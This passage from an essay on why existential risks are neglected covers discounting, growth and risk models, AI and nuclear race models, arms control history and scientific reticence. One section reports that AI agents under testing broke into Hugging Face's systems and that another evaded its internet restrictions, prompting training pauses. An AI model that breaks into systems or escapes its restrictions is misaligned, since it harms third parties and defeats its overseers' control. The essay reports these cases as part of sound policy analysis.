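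Defenders of a positive *δ* often argue that interest rates show savers want a reward for waiting, and that a government spending its citizens' money should respect that preference. However, savers' choices mostly show how they trade off consumption within their own lives, and the unborn take no part in the market. A better defence is that if *δ* is zero and endless generations stand to gain, almost any sacrifice by the present generation can look justified. It is also natural to care more about one's own children than about strangers in the distant future.

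Survey estimates of how strongly people favour the present vary widely. Gottlieb describes a 1992 telephone survey in which respondents valued one life saved now as much as 45 saved in a century, a discount rate of nearly 4 per cent a year. In another study the ratio reached 243 to 1. But when the psychologist Shane Frederick asked people to supply the number themselves, the median answer implied a ratio of only 3.2 to 1. He suspected that people who are offered a choice between fewer lives now and more lives later infer that there must be some reason to discount the later ones. Even 3.2 to 1 favours the present, so Gottlieb's basic claim holds, but in a much milder form.

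Gottlieb doubts that people are responding to time, and prefers the idea that they care less about those who are socially distant from them. Cleopatra was no closer to the people of 1021 than to the people of 2021, so on this theory she would have valued both equally. The distinction matters a great deal for extinction. Venkatesh cites a conservative estimate of 100 trillion future people. If each counted for 1/243 as much as a present person, together they would still count for about 50 times as much as everyone now alive. With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, people born a thousand years from now would count for practically nothing.

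### Does the danger itself make people impatient?

Critics of pure time preference accept one reason for discounting wellbeing, that future people may never exist. Stern set *δ* at 0.1 per cent a year for this reason alone, equivalent to roughly a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each century. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses the same reason to explain why existential risks are neglected.

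In their model, there are only two reasons to discount the future. Each year, every person dies with a constant probability *m*, whatever their age, and humanity dies out with a constant probability *M*. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), the chance of being alive to enjoy it, and so has no reason to distinguish their own death from everyone's.

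Someone who cares about their whole family line also counts births, at a yearly rate *b*, and multiplies by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*). If births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors cancel, leaving 1 − *M*. Children can enjoy benefits that come after their parents die, but extinction would end the whole family line, so having children is no insurance against it. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare reaches the same result in the long run.

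If people who thought *M* was 0.1 per cent learn that it is 1 per cent, the value they place on a benefit a century away falls from about 90 per cent to 37 per cent of its undiscounted value. Every project with distant benefits then looks less attractive. Growiec and Prettner argue that this includes projects to prevent extinction, so people paradoxically have less incentive to remove the danger when they believe it is greater.

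However, nobody in the model can change *M*. Growiec and Prettner concede that the paradox might not hold if people believed a particular measure would lower the risk, which is what a programme against extinction is meant to do. Their model can be extended to check this. If the population is constant and every year of survival is worth 1, the expected value of the future is 1/*M*, or 1,000 years when the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and 100 years when it is 1 per cent. The table shows how many years each of four programmes would add.

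| Programme | Yearly risk now 0.1% | Yearly risk now 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brings the risk down to 0.1% for good | 0 | 900 |
| Halves the risk for good | 1,000 | 100 |
| Halves this year's risk; later risk stays at its present level | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Halves this year's risk; later risk is 0.1% in any case | 0.5 | 5 |

The paradox holds for a programme that permanently halves the risk, which is worth less when the risk is high because the future it protects is shorter. But a programme that removes the extra risk is worth more when that risk is higher, and so is one that helps humanity survive a dangerous year when safer years will follow. A government that can lower the risk may therefore have more reason to act after learning that the risk is high.

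The paradox also does little to explain neglect today. Growiec and Prettner themselves say that governments behave as if *M* were about zero, and a risk that officials don't acknowledge cannot make them impatient. Acknowledging it wouldn't change ordinary impatience much either. A review they cite found an average discount rate of about 33 per cent a year among adults in experiments, so one more percentage point would hardly matter. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner conclude that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial spending on AI safety.

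### Why economists rarely studied extinction

In his lecture, Leigh asked why his fellow economists had written so little about existential risk. They study recessions, floods and wars, most of which end in recovery. They usually measure social welfare by adding up people's wellbeing over time, discounting later years. Leigh multiplies the wellbeing at each date by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A depression reduces wellbeing for some years, while extinction removes all later wellbeing from the sum.

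Economists are also most comfortable analyzing small changes and risks that insurers can price. Insurers can set a premium for house fires because they know that about 1 house in 300 catches fire each year, but nobody has a similar record for human extinction. Leigh thinks economists should still attempt cost-benefit analysis, because without it they have no disciplined way to compare the size of the loss with the cost of preventing it.

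In the Australian Treasury text, Leigh blames underinvestment on future people having no say and on countries free-riding on each other. He adds three other causes. Companies and states gain profit or power from dangerous technologies, while much of the benefit of safeguards goes to others. Officials may underestimate risks for which there is little evidence. Politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster.

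Leigh does not estimate how much each cause contributes, but one of his examples helps to separate them. SARS, Ebola and several other outbreaks had warned governments about new diseases, yet in early 2020 many rich countries were short of protective equipment and tests for COVID-19. A national stockpile of masks mainly protects the country that owns it, and may be needed within a few years, so free-riding and indifference to distant generations do not explain the shortages well. A better explanation is that governments underestimated the risk or expected no credit for preventing it.

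### Are profit-seeking companies to blame?

Critics often accuse companies of short-termism, meaning that managers turn down profitable investments because the profits would arrive too late. Venkatesh cites 2014 research by Davies and colleagues, which found that investors often reward managers for quick returns. Managers may also retire or lose their jobs before a long project pays off. Dividends give them another reason to favour current earnings, since dividends come out of those earnings and investors treat them as a sign that a company is doing well.

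However, markets can sometimes support investments that take decades to pay off. Investors held on to Amazon's shares through years of losses, and drug companies often spend a decade or more developing a medicine before selling it. A resale market can also reward people for planning beyond their own lifetimes. The philosopher John Broome imagines a forester who will die long before her trees mature. She can sell the young forest to someone who will later sell it on, so she has a reason to plant the trees that customers will want centuries from now. Venkatesh replies that war, expropriation or the abolition of money could break this chain of owners, and that a break becomes more likely as the wait gets longer. These examples also don't show that the average company invests so far ahead.

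For extinction risk, the bigger problem is that a company cannot charge most of the people it protects. Venkatesh imagines that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a technology that would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. People would benefit whether or not they paid, so a purely profit-seeking Alphabet would use the technology only if its shareholders' own extra safety was worth more to them than the cost. A company that planned a thousand years ahead would face the same problem. More patience might even increase the risk, since patient investors also fund dangerous technologies that take years to earn a profit.

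Venkatesh also argues that investors will discount the future more heavily than society should. They face every risk that society does, because anything that ended society would wipe out their assets, and they also face risks that society could survive, such as a revolution. An investor who discounts at 1.7 per cent a year, a long-run average return on safe American government debt after inflation, would prefer $20 today to $400 million in a thousand years. But governments do not always discount less than this. When Gottlieb wrote, the United States Environmental Protection Agency was discounting climate damage at 3 per cent.

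In *Moral Philosophy and Politics*, Venkatesh draws two conclusions from his argument. The weaker is that long-term welfare is a reason to make the economy less capitalist, for example by taxing or regulating harmful activities, paying for public goods, or taking control of especially dangerous industries. The stronger is that capitalism should no longer be the main way of organising production, because wealthy owners will use their influence to resist such measures and future people can neither vote nor strike. He is less confident of the stronger conclusion, and admits that elected politicians also answer to people now alive.

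The weaker conclusion follows fairly directly from the public good problem, but the stronger one is hard to reconcile with history. The Soviet Union had no capitalist class, yet it built a huge nuclear arsenal and ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. Venkatesh cites public education as proof that governments can provide public goods without markets, but most of the benefits of schooling stay within the country that pays for it. A socialist country would still receive only its own share of the benefit from preventing extinction.

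### Could growth shorten the dangerous period?

An obvious defence of capitalism is that it has produced rapid growth, which compounds to the great advantage of later generations. Venkatesh, who discusses Cowen's version of this argument, replies that growth cannot compound indefinitely. After 10,000 years of growth at 2 per cent a year, output per atom in the galaxy would be 10 billion billion times today's total world output.

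Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a different case for growth, based on survival. They consider the possibility that humanity is in a "time of perils", when its technology is already dangerous but cannot yet protect it well. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, so faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at each level. For example, a dangerous stage with a risk of 0.2 per cent a year carries about an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe if it lasts 100 years, but only about 9.5 per cent if it lasts 50. Stopping progress partway through would be worse, since even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe practically certain if it lasts long enough.

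This only helps if later technology is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it could be, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. They call the resulting rise and fall in danger an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a hump-shaped curve in economics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that earlier models by Jones and Aschenbrenner produced a similar "pivot to safety" under fairly standard assumptions.

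In the 2024 model, technology *A* would allow a society to consume an amount *A*, but a planner can restrict it to a fraction *x* of that amount for the sake of safety. The yearly risk is

risk = *k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

where *k* is a constant and *β* is larger than *α*. Let *α* be 1 and *β* be 2. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the risk doubles. If the planner halves *x* instead, consumption stays at its old level and the risk falls by half. A society that gives up enough of each gain can therefore become safer as its technology advances.

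Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the best policy can lower existential risk quickly enough to make long-term survival possible if extra consumption loses its value fast enough as people get richer. This can happen even if the planner discounts the future heavily, which is more evidence that impatience need not prevent safety when a government can lower the risk. Expected growth also makes the planner more careful now, because there is more to lose.

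Their result depends on safety measures responding to new dangers. They show that if those measures instead improve on a fixed timetable, speeding up only the dangerous technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Leigh's complaint that the market rewards dangerous capabilities more than safeguards makes this case hard to dismiss. Developing each new technology may also be dangerous in itself, like pulling the trigger in Russian roulette. Going faster would then only bring the danger sooner, while stopping would reduce it. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is "typically positive", which still means that growth can be too fast.

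A commenter in the online discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if extinction risk is low now and very high at its peak. Suppose today's risk is 0.01 per cent a year and getting past the peak carries a 50 per cent chance of extinction. A society that stopped growing now would take nearly 7,000 years to accumulate the same risk. Stopping could be a sensible choice for someone who cares mainly about the next few thousand years, but not for someone who hopes humanity will last millions of years, because it would almost certainly die out long before then.

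These models also don't support leaving companies to themselves. Their planner weighs everyone's safety against everyone's consumption, which no company has a financial reason to do. National governments may not do it either, and *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that a lack of coordination could stop the danger from falling as societies get richer. A commenter in another discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, describes how this could happen if a country keeps spending on war and dangerous technology, however rich it becomes, because it fears being conquered.

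## Why do nations and companies keep racing when all of them face the danger?

A country that fears conquest may keep developing dangerous weapons even if its leaders understand the danger and would stop if everyone else did. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so it arms as well, and both end up poorer and no safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when the weapons for each look alike.

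Rivalry affects two terms of the inequality used earlier to separate the causes of neglect. A country that delays a risky technology may lose ground to its rival, which raises the cost of caution, *c*. If the rival carries on, the delay does little to reduce the danger, which lowers *p*. So leaders may do nothing even if they value survival as much as anyone and judge the odds correctly.

### When trust is enough

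Suppose two countries must each choose between caution and racing. The table shows what the first country gets, and the second faces the same choice.

| First country's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 4 | 1 |
| Racing | 5 or 3 | 2 |

In a simple model of a race between two countries, each scores 5 if it races alone, 4 if neither races, 2 if both race, and 1 if only its rival races. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, because 5 beats 4 and 2 beats 1. So both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because even a country that trusts its rival completely gains by breaking its own word.

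If racing alone is worth 3, a country that expects caution from its rival does best by being cautious too. It races only out of fear that the rival will. If the rival is cautious with probability *q*, caution is worth 1 + 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2 + *q*, so caution is better whenever *q* is above one half. The more racing alone is worth, the more confident a country must be that its rival will be cautious. If racing alone were worth 3.9, the country would need to be about 91 per cent sure.

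That number depends largely on what happens to the winner. A technology that gives its owner lasting power and stays under control might be worth 5, while one that could easily destroy its owner too might be worth 3 or less. Good evidence of danger can therefore turn a hopeless rivalry into one that inspections and honest communication could settle, provided both sides believe the evidence.

Even at 5, caution can last if the countries expect to face the same choice again and each will punish a breach by racing from then on. A country that breaks the agreement gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so caution is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above one third. But this assumes that nobody can win permanently, and many people expect the race to build powerful AI to have a permanent winner.

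### A race in which everyone knows the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) models a winner-takes-all race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

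Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team might have won anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams settle where the gain equals the cost, which gives

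*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if the right-hand side is 1 or more.

Teams choose different safety levels when they know more about capability. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it must take enough risk to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead of equally reckless rivals therefore runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

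The next table applies the model's formulas to a race in which *µ* is 1, so cutting corners can make up for a large gap in ability. The last three columns give the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

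More teams and more enmity both increase the risk in this table. Ignorance of capabilities reduces it, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. When ability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can reduce the risk. With *µ* at 10, an enmity of 1 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is about 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, since only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others. If capabilities are public, the risk instead rises from about 10 per cent with two teams to 22 per cent with five.

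These percentages are not forecasts, because the teams in the model choose only once, all dislike each other equally, and cannot negotiate. "Information" here means knowledge of capability. If teams could also check each other's safety measures, each could promise to be careful as long as the others were, which might well make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

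The model helps explain neglect mainly by showing that the chance of disaster can exceed 80 per cent even when no team is biased or impatient and every team knows exactly how much danger its choices create.

### The bomb and the treaties

Governments faced a similar problem in 1946. The United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control every dangerous nuclear activity. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, wanted to prevent any country from vetoing the punishment of a violator. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls were set up. Neither side would move first, so the plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

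Mistrust explains part of this failure, since neither government could be sure that the other would follow if it held back first. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and some American officials hoped to keep their monopoly for years. If each government preferred being the only one with the bomb to a world without it, putting the plan's steps in a better order would not have saved it.

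By the mid-1980s the world had about 63,000 nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015). Tegmark, a physicist, explains how better missiles made the danger worse. Early missiles were accurate enough to hit a city but not a missile silo, so a country could still strike back after a surprise attack. Accurate missiles on submarines can destroy most silos within 7 to 13 minutes. A country may buy them only to deter an attack, but its rival has to prepare for one. Both the United States and Russia came to keep missiles ready to launch before any explosion had confirmed an attack. Each side's precaution leaves both more exposed to a false alarm. In 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass on a computer warning of an American attack, which turned out to be false.

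The arsenals then shrank, to about 16,000 weapons by 2015. One reason may have been the finding by American and Soviet scientists in the 1980s that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. A country that destroyed its enemy without being hit might still starve. This "nuclear winter" would make racing alone worth much less, as in the change from 5 to 3, and Tegmark notes that both Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev named the research as a major reason for their cuts. But leaders' own accounts of their motives are weak evidence, and Gorbachev also had a failing economy to rescue. Scientists remain uncertain how much smoke a nuclear war would produce and how long it would last.

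Agreements came slowly. Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but their talks in Reykjavik the next year broke down over American missile defence. The dispute illustrates the security dilemma well, since a shield also makes it safer for its owner to attack. The two leaders still agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole category of missiles, and the START I treaty of 1991 required large cuts in long-range weapons, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts.

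The last treaty in this line, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains that each country could carry out up to 18 inspections of the other's sites a year, so neither had to take the other's word. The COVID-19 pandemic halted the inspections in 2020, Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further, and both governments went back to relying mostly on their own intelligence.

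New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits and Washington had declined (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ["How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good"], 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported six-month "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic, which has since run out.

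President Donald Trump wants China to join any new nuclear arms treaty. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller, though the Pentagon expects it to reach about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). Adding a third power makes it harder to agree on fair limits. If all three had equal caps, the United States would be outnumbered two to one if Russia and China acted together. Caps in proportion to today's arsenals would keep China permanently behind.

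On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated the 1985 declaration. They promised talks on nuclear risks but set no deadline or format and did not commit to a treaty (Gulf News, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed the result as an old vow from leaders who don't want to answer to anyone. He may be right, although the 1985 declaration also came with no arms cuts, and the first treaty followed two years later. The three governments currently have no way of checking on each other, and mutual caution depends more on such checks than on another declaration.

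### Companies that give warnings and carry on

AI companies are a current example, because their leaders speak openly about the danger. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman, the head of rival company OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Others, such as the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), soon treated the exchange as a proposal to slow AI down.

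OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their work. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and a pause of several weeks in riskier kinds of training. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering its most capable models, after another agent evaded its internet restrictions on 20 September.

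These pauses suggest that competition leaves companies some choice, since each company stopped some work without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But the August pauses lasted only weeks, and a company whose software breaks into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop it, whatever the company thinks about extinction. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether either company would give up its competitive position for everyone's safety.

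Amodei's three steps are more informative. Anthropic committed unconditionally to the first, letting evaluators in, and Altman promised to match it, but a company loses little of its lead by doing so. It would lose much more by slowing down, which Amodei made conditional on agreement with others. Ten days after his essay appeared, Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5.

A company for which racing alone is worth 3 would behave this way, because it would slow down if it could count on its rivals to do the same. So would a company for which racing alone is worth 5, if it wanted both the prize and credit for its warnings. Some of the people involved also believe that a careful company at the front makes the race safer, which was a reason for founding more than one of these laboratories. If rivals offered limits that outsiders could check, a company that wanted mutual caution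 would accept them, so its response to such an offer would distinguish these motives.

Even companies that sincerely want to slow down together might not manage it. Suppose each of five companies is 80 per cent likely to keep an agreement, and a single defector would ruin it for the rest. The chance that the other four all keep it is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent needed for caution in the earlier example. The companies also disagree about whether they need to slow down. Days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

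### Washington and Beijing

A government could solve the companies' problem by imposing the same limits on all of them, but it would still have to consider companies abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly warned that international controls could hold his country back in its race with China. He too continues the race while acknowledging a danger, since he said in the same speech that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management.

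China's President Xi Jinping spoke more cautiously. According to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), he asked for coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. But China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology, so the difference may be more in tone than in policy.

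In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. It contrasts them with arms control, since neither government has to restrain itself and nobody will verify or enforce anything.

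Such a channel could still prevent a disaster. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by accident. If the other country had no quick way to explain, the victim could mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. The channel would reduce that risk without slowing the race. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

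Chan also suggests that Trump feels free to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead. This fits the race model, in which a leader with a comfortable margin can choose a higher level of safety. American limits on chip exports could therefore improve safety by preserving that margin, but they could also reduce it by increasing enmity. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. In the model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the two sides, so a restriction that doubled the American lead but tripled the enmity would lower safety by a third. Nobody can measure either quantity well enough to say which effect is larger, but a policy based only on the lead ignores the effect of enmity.

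### Pride, fear and fanaticism

Critics often blame nationalism for these failures, but they may mean either of two things by it. One is people's attachment to their nation and its standing in the world. The other is rivalry, where one side's caution gives the other an advantage. Making everyone perfectly impartial would end the attachment, but the rivalry would remain if each side still feared what the other might do.

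Rivalry doesn't require nationalism. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other even though both are American companies based in San Francisco. A strong national identity can also support restraint, as when a government takes pride in having given up nuclear weapons.

But identity can make a rivalry worse. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that Trump told his audience the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". Such pride gives a country a reason other than fear to want first place. Suppose a country would gain 3 in security from racing alone, and 2 more from the glory of winning. With a total of 5, it will race even if it trusts its rival completely. In the race model, national hostility would appear as a higher *e*. Some writers therefore hope that a shared human identity, or even a world government,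 could reduce the pressure to race.

Other writers see a separate danger in fanatical ideologies, whose followers combine absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use any means. These writers count fanaticism among the main causes of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of mass violence since 1800, including the Holocaust. In their view, fanatics threaten humanity even when nobody is racing, because they would use a powerful technology to destroy their enemies or impose their beliefs for ever.

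Fanaticism also undermines the remedies for ordinary rivalry. Armstrong and colleagues excluded from their model any team with an enmity above 1, meaning one that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. The threat of mutual destruction can't restrain someone with that preference, and no fair agreement would have an outcome that both sides welcomed.

It is much less clear how often such people control a state. Critics object that ideology often serves as an excuse for conquests that would have happened anyway. The Mongols tolerated other religions but killed enormous numbers of people, which suggests that an imbalance of power may matter more than belief. But a balance of power doesn't guarantee peace either, since the powers that went to war in 1914 were evenly matched. Nuclear history also gives some reason to doubt that leaders who talk like fanatics will act like fanatics. Mao Zedong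 remarked in 1957 that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and imperialism would be gone. Yet after its first nuclear test in 1964, his government kept its arsenal small and pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. Two or three such regimes are too few to be reassuring, because one exception would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### When rivals have cooperated

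Rival nations can cooperate against a shared danger, as they did to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against the disease in 1958, at the height of the Cold War, and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the World Health Organization's intensified campaign from 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later.

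Incentives explain much of the success of smallpox eradication. A country gained nothing from letting smallpox spread while its rival vaccinated, and every country could stop paying for vaccination once the virus was gone. Richer countries had to help the poorest and most war-torn ones eradicate the virus, but doing so was in their own interest. During the same decades, Soviet scientists were developing smallpox as a weapon. The Soviet government had the same national loyalties in both cases, but it cooperated on eradication, where cheating offered no advantage, and secretly raced to develop weapons, where it thought cheating would help.

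The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, faced a harder problem, because a country could have kept making the cheap chemicals while others paid to replace them. The treaty therefore restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join, and a fund set up in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Both measures reduced the advantage of staying out, and every member state of the United Nations eventually joined. Cheating was still possible, but it could be corrected. In 2018 scientists detected unexpected emissions of a banned chemical. They traced a large share of them to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

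Both successes had advantages that AI and nuclear weapons lack. Vaccines and substitute chemicals were affordable, and no country expected a military advantage from ozone-destroying gases. These successes show that rivals can cooperate on a global danger, but not that they will when caution might weaken them militarily. The American and Soviet agreement of 1987 is better evidence on that point, because the two countries destroyed usable weapons while inspectors watched. AI would be harder to inspect than missiles, because a powerful model is a file that its owner can copy and hide, and checking how carefully a company trained it would require much more access than counting missiles does.

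### Races that were partly imagined

A country can also race against an opponent who is far behind or has stopped. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In 1942 Germany gave up any serious attempt to build one, and by the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence of this. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience when the German threat disappeared. By then the United States wanted the bomb to use against Japan and to gain influence over the Soviet Union.

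In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the error by boasting, and the American build-up that followed gave his successors a real gap to close. A mistaken belief that a rival is racing can therefore start a race, because each side treats the other's preparations as evidence that it must keep up.

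The United States and China do compete in AI products. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in one popular ranking in March 2026. But similar scores don't show that both governments want the same thing. A Chinese researcher quoted in the article attributes China's strength to its large market, its industry and its many applications, which would suit a country that mainly wants to use AI in factories and services. Nor can a ranking of chatbots show whether the first to build a superhuman AI would dominate the world, as some believe.

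Many people have reasons to exaggerate a race. Officials can use a foreign threat to win larger budgets, and companies can cite one to resist regulation. The threat may still be real, but these motives are a good reason to ask for evidence of the rival's actual plans, because evidence could correct a mistaken belief about them.

### Would falling behind be worse?

Defenders of racing can accept everything so far and still argue that caution by one side alone is the worst choice. In the first table, a cautious country that faces a racer gets 1, less than the 2 it would get by racing. If the rival is a ruthless dictatorship, the true payoff for caution may be much lower than 1. The scientists who urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons in 1939 reasoned this way about Germany, and nobody then could have known they were wrong.

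Whether racing is safer than slowing down can depend on small differences in estimates of risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country that races is certain to win, but has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it slows down, it has a 30 per cent chance of losing to a rival, but only a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. If the rival's victory would bring a 50 per cent chance of extinction or permanent tyranny, the total risk from slowing down is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%, or 22 per cent, and racing is slightly safer. If the rival's figure is 40 per cent, the total falls to 19 per cent and slowing down is safer, but nobody knows any of these numbers to within ten percentage points.

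Each side is also likely to choose estimates that favour itself. American officials may think China is the reckless party while Chinese officials think the same of the United States, and if both race for that reason, at least one of them is making the world more dangerous by its own standards. The calculation also treats the danger of racing as fixed at 20 per cent, even though a rival may speed up in response and increase it.

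Even when the defence succeeds, it only justifies refusing to slow down alone, which is less than its users often claim. A government that believes its rival is reckless has especially strong reason to want an agreement that binds the rival, as long as it can verify compliance. Fear of China could justify Trump in refusing to slow down first, but it doesn't explain why he would also reject limits that applied to both countries.

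## Do the habits of science lead researchers to overlook the worst cases?

Whether a government should race or slow down can depend on a few percentage points of estimated risk, and governments get most of these estimates from scientists. If scientists regularly understate extreme dangers, even a patient government with no rivals would do too little, because its estimate of *p* would be too low.

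Critics say that scientists understate alarming findings, study likely outcomes far more than extreme ones, lose standing if they raise speculative dangers, and judge the safety of their own experiments too leniently. Any of these criticisms could be true without the others. For example, researchers who report every result accurately may still never have studied the worst case.

### Do scientists understate what they find?

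Climate science is a good test case because researchers have published forecasts since the late 1980s that can be compared with what happened. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the NASA climate scientist James Hansen argued that scientists' reticence kept the public from hearing how worried experts were. He had asserted that seas were likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. In a court case, a lawyer for the car industry challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't name one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations and emails.

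*Climate change prediction* (2013), by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, compared old forecasts with later measurements. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. It rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than the models predicted. Temperatures mostly matched the forecasts, though the first IPCC report predicted too much warming.

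Brysse and colleagues call this pattern "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists demand more evidence for a shocking conclusion than for a mild one because they value restraint and calm so highly. Political attacks may strengthen the habit, but it also appears where no industry has anything at stake. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because they were used to explaining the Earth's history by gradual change.

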